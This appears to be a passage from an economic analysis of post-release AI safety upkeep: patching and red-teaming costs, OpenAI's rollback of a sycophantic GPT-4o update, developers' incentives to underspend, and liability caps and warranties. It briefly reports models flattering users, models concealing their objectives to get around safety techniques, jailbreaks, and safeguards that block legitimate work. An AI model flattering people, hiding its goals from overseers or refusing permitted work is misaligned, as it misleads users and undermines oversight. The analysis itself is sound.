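Other ways of combining the repairs did worse. When the researchers trained a second patch and placed it next to the first, the toxic share was 83 percent. When they averaged two separately trained patches, the share returned to 100 percent.

If each fault adds one test to the collection and each patch requires running every test collected so far, ten patches require 55 test runs in total and twenty require 210. Automation keeps this increase manageable, but tests that need an expert to read the answers are harder to repeat so often.

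### An incident from detection to correction

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed bad ideas, and could encourage anger or impulsive decisions.

OpenAI later explained that the new version combined several changes, including training that rewarded answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but together they probably weakened the training that had kept flattery in check. Automated tests gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release.

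Staff watched users' reactions over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night they changed its standing instructions, a quick fix that reduced some of the harm. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they had to avoid causing new problems while moving such a large service.

OpenAI then said it would test for sycophancy before release, treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions. Some of the incident's cost is permanent because staff now have to run and read more tests before every update.

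OpenAI did not publish what the episode cost. The direct expenses were probably engineers' time and the computing used for a version it had to withdraw. A developer without weekend staff or a working earlier version would have needed longer to respond, and hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week. Preparing for incidents is mostly a fixed cost, while the harm from a slow response grows with the number of users.

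Larkfield's $40 million does not include the cost of an event like this. If Larkfield expected one $15 million incident every three years, it should budget another $5 million a year, which would raise its upkeep from 4 to 4.5 percent of revenue. It would need the full $15 million in the year the incident happened.

### Keeping old versions alive

Customers often stay with an old model because they have tested their own products with it, so the developer has to maintain several versions. Even a single set of weights can require more than one set of tests. According to Sacra, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but has different safeguards and is available only through restricted programmes.

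Suppose Larkfield releases a second model and its total revenue stays at $1,000 million, $900 million from the new model and $100 million from the old one. Screening and review still cost $30 million. If red-teaming and patching cost $10 million for each version, total upkeep rises from $40 million to $50 million. The company can easily afford that, but upkeep for the old version now costs $13 million on $100 million of revenue: $10 million for red-teaming and patching, and $3 million for its share of screening and review.

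Sharing work between versions of a model would reduce maintenance costs. Arif and colleagues used one safer model, Aya-23, to help create patches for two versions of Llama, so a developer may need only one reference model for a whole product range. The developer would still have to train and test a separate patch for each version. It would also have to test each version for the fault, since a fault in one may be absent from another.

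If an old version also has to answer immediately, the developer must keep it loaded on some machines even during quiet hours, and those machines can't be used for anything else. Spare capacity can be expensive. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic arranges long-term computing 12 to 18 months ahead and rents more at short notice when it runs out. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more."

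### Where the money appears in the accounts

Companies usually divide their expenses by purpose. Cost of revenue covers delivering a service to customers, so running a safety classifier on their requests fits there. Training a new classifier looks more like research and development, while the pay of investigators and lawyers may go into general overheads. The boundaries are not always clear. US accounting rules generally exclude routine improvements to an existing product from research and development, but a method developed to patch one model may also be used in the next.

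Anthropic's accounts show the scale of its overall spending and revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) lists data centre capacity as the company's largest expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, compared with revenue of $16.286 billion.

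Anthropic then amended its filing to add the third quarter, for which Rijo reports revenue of $16.956 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | $16.286bn | $8.945bn | –$0.693bn |
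| Third quarter | $16.956bn | $9.863bn | –$0.567bn |
| Nine months | $33.242bn | $18.808bn | –$1.260bn |

The compute line covers training and research as well as answering customers' requests. Sacra warns that it therefore cannot be used to calculate Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Nor can it be used to calculate what the company spends on screening. If all $18.808 billion had gone to serving customers, each 1 percent of screening overhead would have cost $188 million over the nine months, so the real amount must be lower.

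OpenAI's accounts are even harder to use for this purpose. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites press reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. About 81 percent of the cost of revenue went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. If OpenAI's classifiers run on the same machines as its models, much of its screening cost is probably part of those payments.

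No leading AI developer appears to publish a total for its spending on safety maintenance. Sacra's breakdown of Anthropic's finances contains no such figure, although the company's legal purpose, as given in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance this purpose against its shareholders' financial interests, but that duty does not specify how much to spend on maintenance.

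A company could publish a total for these costs. Facebook said in 2021 that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and expected to spend more than $5 billion that year, or a little over 4 percent of its 2021 revenue. Much of that money went to moderating what people posted, which is different from maintaining a model, and Facebook chose what to count. Still, its spending suggests that Larkfield's 4 percent is not absurd for a large online service.

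Four percent of Anthropic's revenue over nine months would be $1.33 billion, slightly more than its operating loss for the period. Spending of that size would matter to investors, who cannot currently tell whether the company spends more or less than that.

Safety upkeep as a percentage of revenue can also change quickly even when the upkeep itself does not. Parekh (2026) calculated in *AI* that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. A safety measure that added 5 percent to all computing costs would have cost almost 13 cents per dollar of revenue in the 2025 quarter and about 2.4 cents in the 2026 quarter. An outsider who saw only the falling percentage might wrongly conclude that the company had become less careful.

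### What happens when revenue falls

Suppose Larkfield's model eventually loses customers to newer ones, and its revenue and use fall to a tenth of their earlier level. Serving now costs $40 million, screening $2 million and review $1 million, but red-teaming still costs $6 million and patching $4 million. Upkeep has fallen from $40 million to $13 million, but its share of revenue has risen from 4 to 13 percent.

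In general, Larkfield's upkeep takes

3% + $10 million / yearly revenue

The 3 percent pays for screening and review, and the $10 million pays for red-teaming and patching. The next table also shows the effect of replacing Larkfield's screening with systems that have the overheads Anthropic reported.

| Yearly revenue | Upkeep with 5% screening overhead | With 23.7% overhead | With 1% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
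| $1,000m | 4.0% | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| $100m | 13.0% | 20.5% | 11.4% |
| $50m | 23.0% | 30.5% | 21.4% |

Cheaper screening saves the most while the model is popular. Cutting the overhead from 5 to 1 percent saves Larkfield $16 million a year at full revenue, but only $1.6 million once revenue has fallen to a tenth of that level. By then, most of the bill is for testers and engineers. Better automation or sharing tests with a newer model could reduce that part.

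Larkfield can still afford the work for a long time. At $100 million of revenue, it has $60 million left after serving costs, and upkeep takes $13 million of that. The model covers its serving and upkeep costs until revenue drops below about $17.5 million a year. Well before then, managers could add several million dollars a year to profit by dismissing the red team, and most customers would not notice until something went wrong.

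## Why a developer may spend too little on upkeep

Larkfield's managers can raise profit by dismissing the red team because much of the harm from a neglected model would fall on other people. How much they would cut depends on how much of the harm Larkfield would have to pay for.

### The developer's choice

Suppose Larkfield faces one kind of serious incident, such as a jailbreak that lets criminals use its model to break into hospitals' computers. The damage would be $2,000 million, counting everyone's losses. Larkfield chooses the upkeep that minimises its own expected cost:

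m + s × H × p(m)

Here m is yearly upkeep, H is the harm from an incident and s is the share of that harm that falls on Larkfield, with money in millions of dollars. The chance of an incident in a given year, p(m), falls as upkeep rises:

p(m) = 0.2 × e^(−m/10)

With no upkeep the chance is 20 percent, and each extra $10 million spent on upkeep cuts it by about 63 percent. These numbers are invented, as are Larkfield's accounts.

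Each additional million dollars of upkeep removes about a tenth of the remaining chance of an incident, so Larkfield gains by spending more until its own expected loss, s × H × p, falls to $10 million. If Larkfield bears all the harm, it stops when the chance reaches 0.5 percent, which takes about $37 million a year. If it bears a quarter, an incident would cost it only $500 million, so it stops at 2 percent, after spending about $23 million. With amounts in millions of dollars, Larkfield's best upkeep spending is 10 × ln(s × H / 50), where ln is the natural logarithm.

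| Larkfield's share of the harm | Upkeep it chooses | Yearly chance of an incident | Expected harm to everyone | Upkeep plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $36.9m | 0.5% | $10m | $46.9m |
| 50% | $30.0m | 1% | $20m | $50.0m |
| 25% | $23.0m | 2% | $40m | $63.0m |
| 10% | $13.9m | 5% | $100m | $113.9m |
| 2.5% | $0 | 20% | $400m | $400.0m |

Larkfield's current budget of $40 million is slightly more than the best amount for society. If the company bears a quarter of the harm, cutting the budget to $23 million leaves it $8.8 million a year better off, after allowing for its own extra risk, and leaves everyone else $24.5 million worse off.

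Most of the waste in the table occurs where the developer bears the smallest share of the harm. A developer that bears half the harm spends $7 million less than it should, but the total cost is only $3 million above the minimum. If it bears a tenth, the total cost is more than twice the minimum. A law or contract that raised a developer's share from 10 to 50 percent would therefore reduce the total cost much more than one that raised it from 50 to 100 percent.

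The share is below 100 percent partly because victims may not know that a model was involved, and partly because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the prospectus treats harms as possible costs to Anthropic and leaves out the losses to everyone else. Chakravorti and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, including the case of someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged. The omission is normal, because a prospectus is meant to tell investors about their own risks. But managers who answer to those investors have a reason to count only the company's own costs when they budget for upkeep.

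### What the formula leaves out

No developer knows its own p(m). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are. A wrong guess about p(m) can greatly change how much upkeep seems best. If Larkfield needed $20 million to achieve what $10 million achieves in the formula, its best upkeep when bearing all the harm would be $60 million instead of $37 million.

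The formula also treats upkeep as if it only prevented incidents. Incident response mostly limits the damage once an incident has begun, so it lowers H more than p. The formula also covers only one year, but the effects of neglect may take longer to appear. A manager who cuts testing in March might collect a bonus in December and leave the company before anyone exploits the faults the testers would have found.

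Attackers respond to defences, too. If Larkfield's competitors improve their classifiers and Larkfield does not, criminals may move to Larkfield's model, which would raise the chance of an incident even though the company's budget has stayed the same. Deployers, such as hospitals, may also do less testing of their own if they believe Larkfield tests thoroughly.

### Releasing first and fixing later

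A developer also decides how many faults to leave in a model at release. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) modelled a software company that can release a faulty product early and repair it afterwards. Their central point is that a patch costs about the same to make however many customers receive it, and almost nothing to distribute. A carmaker that recalls a faulty brake, by contrast, must pay for a new part and a mechanic's time for every car. A software company that expects more customers therefore has more reason to release early and repair later.

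In the model, a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer faults, than would be best for society, so software companies do not always release too early. A likely reason is that the monopolist ignores the part of customers' gain from early use that it cannot charge for. The software monopolist still releases a product with more faults than a maker of physical goods facing similar costs would, but it spends more on support afterwards. An earlier version by Arora and colleagues (2003) included a second company. In that version, the company whose product customers value more releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more faults, and makes up for them with more patching.

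Whether early release is efficient depends on how much harm the model's faults do before they are patched. Larkfield earns $600 million a year after serving costs, or $50 million a month. Suppose another month of testing would remove some faults that would cost $4 million to patch after release. If those faults do $20 million of harm before they are patched, early release costs society $24 million and waiting costs at least $50 million, so Larkfield should release. If they do $80 million of harm, early release costs $84 million, and waiting may be better. But a developer that bears only a quarter of the harm counts $20 million of it plus the $4 million for patching, and releases anyway.

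Competition makes early release harder to justify. If Larkfield's customers would have used another company's model during that month, Larkfield would still have lost the $50 million by waiting, but much of it would have gone to the competitor and society would have lost little.

August and Niculescu (2013) describe other advantages of releasing early. The product sells for longer before it becomes outdated, and users help find the faults. They quote Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, as saying that error reports helped the company eliminate more than half of the errors in Office XP with one update. Relying on users to find faults works less well for jailbreaks, because someone who finds one may want to keep using it, whereas someone whose spreadsheet crashes wants Microsoft to fix it.

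Some patches for AI models add work to every request, so their cost is not fixed. For these patches, a larger market gives the developer less incentive to patch than Arora and colleagues' model implies. Their argument applies best to repairs a developer can make once, such as retraining a classifier without making it larger.

### The pull of the next model

Many of the people who could maintain an old model could also build a new one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from teams that train and run its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. A company can just as easily move staff from safety work to building new models.

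Larkfield could gain from moving engineers off upkeep even if this sped up its next model only slightly. Suppose the company already spends only $23 million on upkeep, bears a quarter of the harm from an incident, and moves $4 million worth of engineers to the next model. The chance of an incident rises from 2 to 3 percent, and Larkfield's own expected loss rises by $4.9 million. If the new model would bring in another $600 million a year after serving costs, releasing it three days earlier would make up for that loss. Total expected harm would still rise by almost $20 million.

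Safety upkeep and new development also compete for computing power, because a machine rerunning old safety tests cannot train a new model at the same time. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic was using almost all its revenue for research and development, compared with up to 15 percent at Google. Some of that research concerns safety, but the company also needs much higher revenue to meet its spending commitments. Its final prospectus showed $900.9 billion in committed infrastructure spending, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). That is 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of the year.

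Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models help to build their successors. If its managers believe that, they will find it hard to assign their best engineers to last year's model. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept pushing ahead.

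### What customers can see

A bank choosing between two models can compare their prices, speed and answers, but it cannot easily see how many people are attacking each model to find its faults. If a competitor offered the same service as Larkfield but spent $20 million less on upkeep, it could charge 2 percent less, and the bank would have no good way to tell that it was buying a more dangerous product. The bank would learn little even from a year without incidents, because in the formula a developer that spends $23 million has a 98 percent chance of getting through the year safely, and one that spends $37 million has a 99.5 percent chance.

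Customers notice when safeguards get in their way. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, while Anthropic advertised that its new models would interrupt people less. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures of 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60 percent fewer per session on cybersecurity. Either a more accurate classifier or a more lenient one could produce such a drop, and a customer who sees only the interruptions cannot tell which it was.

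Outside inspectors could help by publishing what a developer spends on old models and how quickly it fixes them. Customers could then choose a well-maintained model and pay more for it. Anthropic has given staff from the AI evaluator METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). But access to the models alone would not show inspectors what the developer spends.

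### Reasons to keep spending

A developer that sells access by the month has future income to protect. If an incident cost Larkfield ten months of income after serving costs, it would lose $500 million, which is a quarter of the harm in the formula. So even without lawsuits, Larkfield would spend about $23 million a year on upkeep.

This incentive weakens as a model loses customers. Once the model's revenue falls to $100 million, ten months of income after serving costs is $50 million, or 2.5 percent of the harm. The formula then gives a best upkeep of zero, although H has not changed. Larkfield has more reason to maintain the old model if an incident would also drive customers away from its newer ones. It could instead avoid the risk by switching the old model off.

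Hosting gives a developer another reason to care about faults. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) points out that a company running software for its customers bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run their own copies. If a fault crashes Larkfield's servers, Larkfield has to restart them. But this incentive applies only to faults that harm the host, and a jailbreak that helps a fraudster may not harm it.

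Business customers can demand more than individuals can, and they matter a great deal to some developers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers. Many of these customers can leave at short notice, so losing their trust would cost a developer a lot of revenue. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists damaged trust and slower adoption among the ways a safety failure could hurt investors. But these customers want protection for themselves. A bank will press its supplier to keep account details private, but it has less reason to ask whether the same model helps strangers write malware. Business customers can also resist safety maintenance, as they did over Anthropic's storage of their data.

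Reputation has a small but measurable effect on share prices. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Do Security Vulnerability Announcements Impact Software Vendors*, collected reports of software vulnerabilities from national newspapers and industry sources. They used an event study, which compares a company's share price after some news with the price expected without it. On average, a software company lost about 0.6 percent of its market value when a vulnerability became public.

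If investors valued Larkfield at $10 billion, a 0.6 percent loss would be $60 million. If that were all the company stood to lose, it would spend less than $2 million a year on upkeep, according to the formula. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since most vulnerability reports describe a weakness, not a disaster, and a $2 billion incident would surely lower the share price more. But it suggests that routine bad publicity alone is a weak incentive.

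The penalty also applies only to faults that people hear about. Telang and Wattal found that a company's shares did no better when it disclosed a flaw itself than when an outsider did. A company may therefore prefer to include the repair in its next version without announcing it. Publishing repairs may even lower its share price slightly. Anthony Bettini, a researcher at the security firm McAfee, found that Microsoft's share price was routinely lower on the days it released patches, and attributed much of this to press coverage. The dips were minor and short-lived, according to TechCentral.ie's *Security disclosures tip the stock market* (2008).

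Competition sometimes pushes companies to patch. When several products share a flaw, the first company to fix it alerts attackers to the weakness in the others and makes slower companies look bad. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) tested for such effects by comparing flaws shared by different numbers of companies. It found evidence that patching time depended both on direct rivals and on companies in other markets with the same flaw. AI developers might feel similar pressure over a jailbreak that works on many models, at least once it becomes public.

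### Anthropic's release pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of its most capable new models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and that the company had accepted "costly delays". Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model while it tested further and strengthened its monitoring. This is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up sales because its safeguards are not ready.

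Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, mainly to protect its weights from theft and improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Keeping a model with $1 billion in yearly revenue off the market for six weeks would cost Larkfield about $69 million after serving costs, more than its upkeep budget for a year. The loss would be smaller if customers kept paying for an older model while they waited.

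Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market next opened. Perhaps investors expected careful behaviour to be profitable, but one morning's price is weak evidence. Rumours that weekend that the company had found ways to defeat encryption may also have affected the price.

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that good practices spread because companies compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, and he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". Competition for staff may work better for practices that outsiders can see, such as delaying a release, than for the dull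 work of retesting an old model.

Anthropic has also told investors that caution could be bad for business. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports the company's warning that delaying, restricting or cancelling a release because a model needs more testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. The final prospectus added that safety measures might slow the company's progress compared with competitors and affect revenue growth. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, and the same filing warns that a severe incident could damage customers' trust. The warnings show that Anthropic sees business risks in both caution and severe incidents, but not which it considers larger.

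The company's legal form gives its directors some room to be cautious. They must weigh the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally has the power to elect most of the board. In the formula, caring about other people's losses has the same effect as bearing more of them. If Larkfield bore a quarter of the harm and its directors gave the rest a third of the weight they gave the company's own losses, they would act as if the company bore half. Upkeep would rise from $23 million to $30 million.

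The directors would still have to worry about competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases together. If every developer had to wait until its safeguards were ready, a cautious company would lose fewer customers by waiting.

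## What contracts and warranties promise customers

Business customers could use their contracts to make a developer bear more of the cost of neglecting a model. In their standard published terms, however, the main AI suppliers promise almost nothing about a model's upkeep and limit what a customer can recover when something goes wrong.

### The standard terms

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, customers take the service "as is". Anthropic does not promise accurate answers or uninterrupted access, and it leaves customers to judge whether an answer suits their purpose. Its liability to a customer is capped at the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, even when Anthropic has been negligent. Customers cannot claim for lost profits, lost data or the cost of buying a substitute.

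OpenAI promised slightly more in its services agreement of May 2025, which says the service will match its documentation "in all material respects". A customer could therefore complain if a documented feature did not work, but a jailbreak that the documentation never ruled out is probably not a breach. OpenAI also refused to guarantee "that defects will be corrected", and ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026), a record from an archive of companies' terms, shows the same wording in July 2026.

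Google Cloud uses a similar disclaimer and the same twelve-month cap.

| Supplier | Promise about performance | Liability cap | Main exceptions to the cap | Notice of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | 12 months' fees | Indemnities | 30 days before ending the contract |
| OpenAI | Matches its documentation | 12 months' fees | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Notice if an update materially reduces functions |
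| Google Cloud | Service-level agreements | 12 months' fees, or $5,000 for free services | Indemnities, fraud, infringing the other side's intellectual property | 12 months before discontinuing a service |

Google's twelve months' notice is the closest of these terms to a support period, but it has large exceptions. Google can give less notice if it offers a similar replacement, or if it needs to avoid "a substantial economic or material technical burden". An old model that costs more to maintain than it earns might well qualify as such a burden, so the promise is weakest for the models Google is most likely to discontinue. Google can also end an individual customer's cloud contract with 30 days' notice.

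Anthropic may suspend a customer's access, without liability, if serving that customer would materially increase its costs. An OpenAI customer who receives notice of a reduced service has five business days to decide whether to leave, which is hardly enough time for a bank to finish testing a replacement model. ConductAtlas found that deadline still in the agreement dated January 2026.

None of these notice periods obliges the supplier to keep patching the model in the meantime.

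### What the indemnities cover

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a stated kind of claim. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all offer one for intellectual property. If a publisher sues a customer because the model's answer copied a book, the supplier defends the customer and pays the damages. The standard indemnities do not cover losses from a jailbreak that leaks account details or helps a fraudster.

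The intellectual property promise can be expensive. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed uncapped indemnities and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. Anthropic's public terms exempt both sides' indemnities from the twelve-month limit on liability, so a customer who pays $10,000 a year could in principle cost Anthropic millions in a copyright case.

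It makes sense for developers to bear this risk because they choose the training data, and customers cannot inspect it. Customers cannot inspect a model's safety training either, so the same reasoning supports some protection against safety failures. One difference is that a safety failure often depends much more on what the customer has connected the model to.

Suppliers attach conditions to their indemnities. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw the indemnity for a model's output if the customer modified it, or disabled or ignored relevant safety features. Google Cloud limits its additional AI indemnity to listed services and, for its main models, to generally available versions.

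To keep Microsoft's protection against copyright claims on its Azure OpenAI service, a customer must test its own product for copied material, by red-teaming or an equivalent method, and keep the report in case of a claim. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* also requires standing instructions to the model not to infringe copyright. For open-ended text and code, the customer must turn on a filter against jailbreaks. When Microsoft adds a requirement for an existing service, customers have six months to comply. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, notes that customers who connect an outside model to Microsoft's Copilot Studio can lose the protection for that model's output.

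Customers also give indemnities, and these matter more for safety failures. OpenAI's and Google's customers must cover claims related to the applications they build. Anthropic asks less of its customers, who cover claims about the data they supply and about uses that break its rules. These indemnities also fall outside the cap. Suppose Larkfield copied OpenAI's terms, and a bank's chatbot running on Larkfield's model gave away a stranger's personal details. If the stranger sued Larkfield, the bank might have to pay for Larkfield's defence and any damages.

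People outside the contract never agreed to its terms and get no rights from it. Google's terms give third parties no benefits unless the contract expressly includes them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) concludes that suppliers' liability caps push the remaining risk to deployers, and from them to consumers.

### What twelve months' fees leave the customer to bear

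Suppose the bank pays Larkfield $2 million a year. A jailbreak exposes the bank's customer records, and the bank spends $20 million on investigation, notices and compensation and loses $10 million in business. The contract excludes liability for lost business and caps Larkfield's liability for the rest at $2 million. The bank therefore bears at least $28 million of its $30 million loss, or 93 percent.

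The bank may well bear the whole loss. To collect even the $2 million, it has to show that Larkfield broke a promise or a legal duty, and a developer that sells its model "as is" has made few promises. If the bank had been a customer for only three months and had paid $500,000, it could collect no more than that.

The cap also weakens Larkfield's reason to maintain the model. In the $2,000 million hospital incident from the previous section, suppose all the hospitals were Larkfield's customers and together paid it $20 million a year. Larkfield would owe them at most $20 million. In the formula, a developer spends nothing on upkeep until it stands to lose more than $50 million, so this contractual liability alone would give Larkfield no reason to spend anything on upkeep. A cap of five times yearly fees would raise the liability to $100 million and justify about $7 million of upkeep.

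Disputes teach other customers little, because Anthropic and OpenAI send most of them to arbitration, which usually takes place in private.

### CrowdStrike and Delta

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's software look for a twenty-first input when only twenty existed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers one at a time.

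Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the "single-digit millions", less than 2 percent of the losses Delta claimed. They also blamed Delta for recovering more slowly than other airlines.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. It argued that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent because testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault. It also accused CrowdStrike of computer trespass, saying that Delta had turned off automatic updates and received this one anyway. In May 2025 the judge let both claims go ahead, along with part of a fraud claim. The judge did not decide whether Delta's account was true or how much it could recover, and CrowdStrike's lawyer still expected the contract to limit any damages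 to less than $10 million.

Delta had to argue gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, because ordinary carelessness would probably have limited its damages to the capped amount. OpenAI's terms lift the cap for gross negligence. Anthropic's terms include no such exception, but they apply the cap only as far as the law allows, and courts often refuse to enforce caps in cases of gross negligence.

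The case also shows that patching can be risky for an AI developer. It is easy to identify who released a bad patch and when, but much harder to trace the harm from a missing patch to a decision. A developer worried only about lawsuits might therefore patch too little. A contract that penalises bad patches should also penalise late ones.

### What deployers pay for themselves

Because the supplier promises so little, a careful deployer buys or builds its own protection. One option is a paid guardrail service, which screens a model's inputs and outputs. In December 2024, Amazon cut the price of content filtering in its Bedrock Guardrails service to $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each.

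At 2 cents a request, the bank can buy 100 million requests a year for its $2 million. If each request and its answer together fill six text units, screening them all at Amazon's price would cost $90,000 a year.

Retesting can cost more. Suppose the bank keeps 1,000 test conversations and runs each ten times on every new version, because the answers vary. If staff take five minutes to check each answer and cost $60 an hour, one round costs $50,000, and testing four new versions a year costs $200,000. The bank has little control over this expense, because Larkfield decides how often the model changes.

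The bank also has to store the logs and read the alerts. If the filter wrongly flags 0.05 percent of requests, the bank gets 50,000 false alarms a year, which cost $250,000 to read at the same rate. Altogether, the bank spends $540,000 a year on its own safety work, in addition to what it pays Larkfield and equal to 27 percent of that amount.

Agents, which act on a user's behalf as well as answering questions, add to the work. OpenAI makes customers responsible for what its agents do, including their purchases, and for supervising them. According to ConductAtlas, Google extended its usage restrictions to AI agents in October 2026, along with the customer's duty to indemnify Google for breaking them. Google also charges separately for technical support. It bars uses in which a failure could reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or damage to property, so some of the customers who would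 lose the most from a failure cannot use its standard service for their riskiest work.

### Why a seller might offer a warranty

Economists explain warranties in three ways, and each bears on whether a developer would offer one for safety.

A warranty can signal quality. Suppose a developer promises its customers $500 million if a serious incident occurs. A developer that spends $37 million a year on upkeep has a 0.5 percent chance of paying each year, so the promise costs it $2.5 million a year on average. One that spends $23 million has a 2 percent chance, so the same promise costs it $10 million. If customers will pay $5 million more a year for a model with the warranty, only the more careful developer gains by offering it. Customers can therefore learn something from the warranty about upkeep, which they cannot observe directly. The signal fails if the careless developer expects to go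 bankrupt before paying, or does not know how risky its own model is.

A warranty also gives the seller a reason to take care. Larkfield stood to lose $500 million from an incident and chose to spend $23 million on upkeep. If a warranty added another $500 million to that loss, its best level of upkeep spending would rise to $30 million.

The remaining explanation is that a warranty divides the work of preventing and insuring against losses between seller and buyer. The legal scholar George Priest argued in 1981 that sellers cover the losses they can prevent or insure against more cheaply than buyers can, and exclude the rest. For example, Larkfield can fix a weakness in its model for every customer at once, while the bank decides which accounts its chatbot may read. This explanation fits Microsoft's conditions well, since a customer knows its own product better than Microsoft does.

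The division is difficult because moral hazard affects both buyer and seller. Suppose the bank has a 3 percent chance each year of its $30 million loss. Reading the alerts costs $250,000 and cuts that chance by 1.5 percentage points, which saves $450,000 on average. Extra testing by Larkfield costs $90,000 and cuts it by another 0.5 points, which saves $150,000 on average, so both are worth doing.

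No simple percentage split of the loss gets the bank to read alerts and Larkfield to do the testing. Larkfield does the testing only if it covers at least 60 percent of the loss, but the bank stops reading alerts if Larkfield covers more than 44 percent, because reading them then saves the bank less than it costs.

Putting conditions on the cover solves this better than splitting the loss by percentage. Larkfield could cover most of the loss, but only if the bank reads its alerts. The bank then reads them to keep its cover, and Larkfield does the testing to avoid paying. The condition works only if Larkfield can check what the bank did, which is presumably why Microsoft asks customers to keep a report.

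### A safety warranty for a model

Such a warranty for Larkfield would have to define a defect. A brake is defective if it does not stop the car as designed. Nobody can specify how a language model should respond to every request, and a warranty against all jailbreaks would be breached on the first day. Attackers also cause jailbreaks deliberately, and a lock is not defective just because a skilled burglar can pick it. The same jailbreak may work once in fifty tries, and some successful ones produce nothing dangerous.

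Larkfield could instead promise a limit on the share of attacks that succeed. Anthropic's classifiers let through 4.4 percent of 10,000 machine-written attacks, so suppose Larkfield promises to stay below 5 percent in a similar test. The test has to be large because the results vary by chance. If the true rate is 4.4 percent, 10,000 attacks would usually produce between 400 and 480 successes, below the limit of 500. A bank that tried only 200 attacks might see anywhere from 3 to 15 successes, and because the limit would be 10, it could not tell whether Larkfield had kept its promise.

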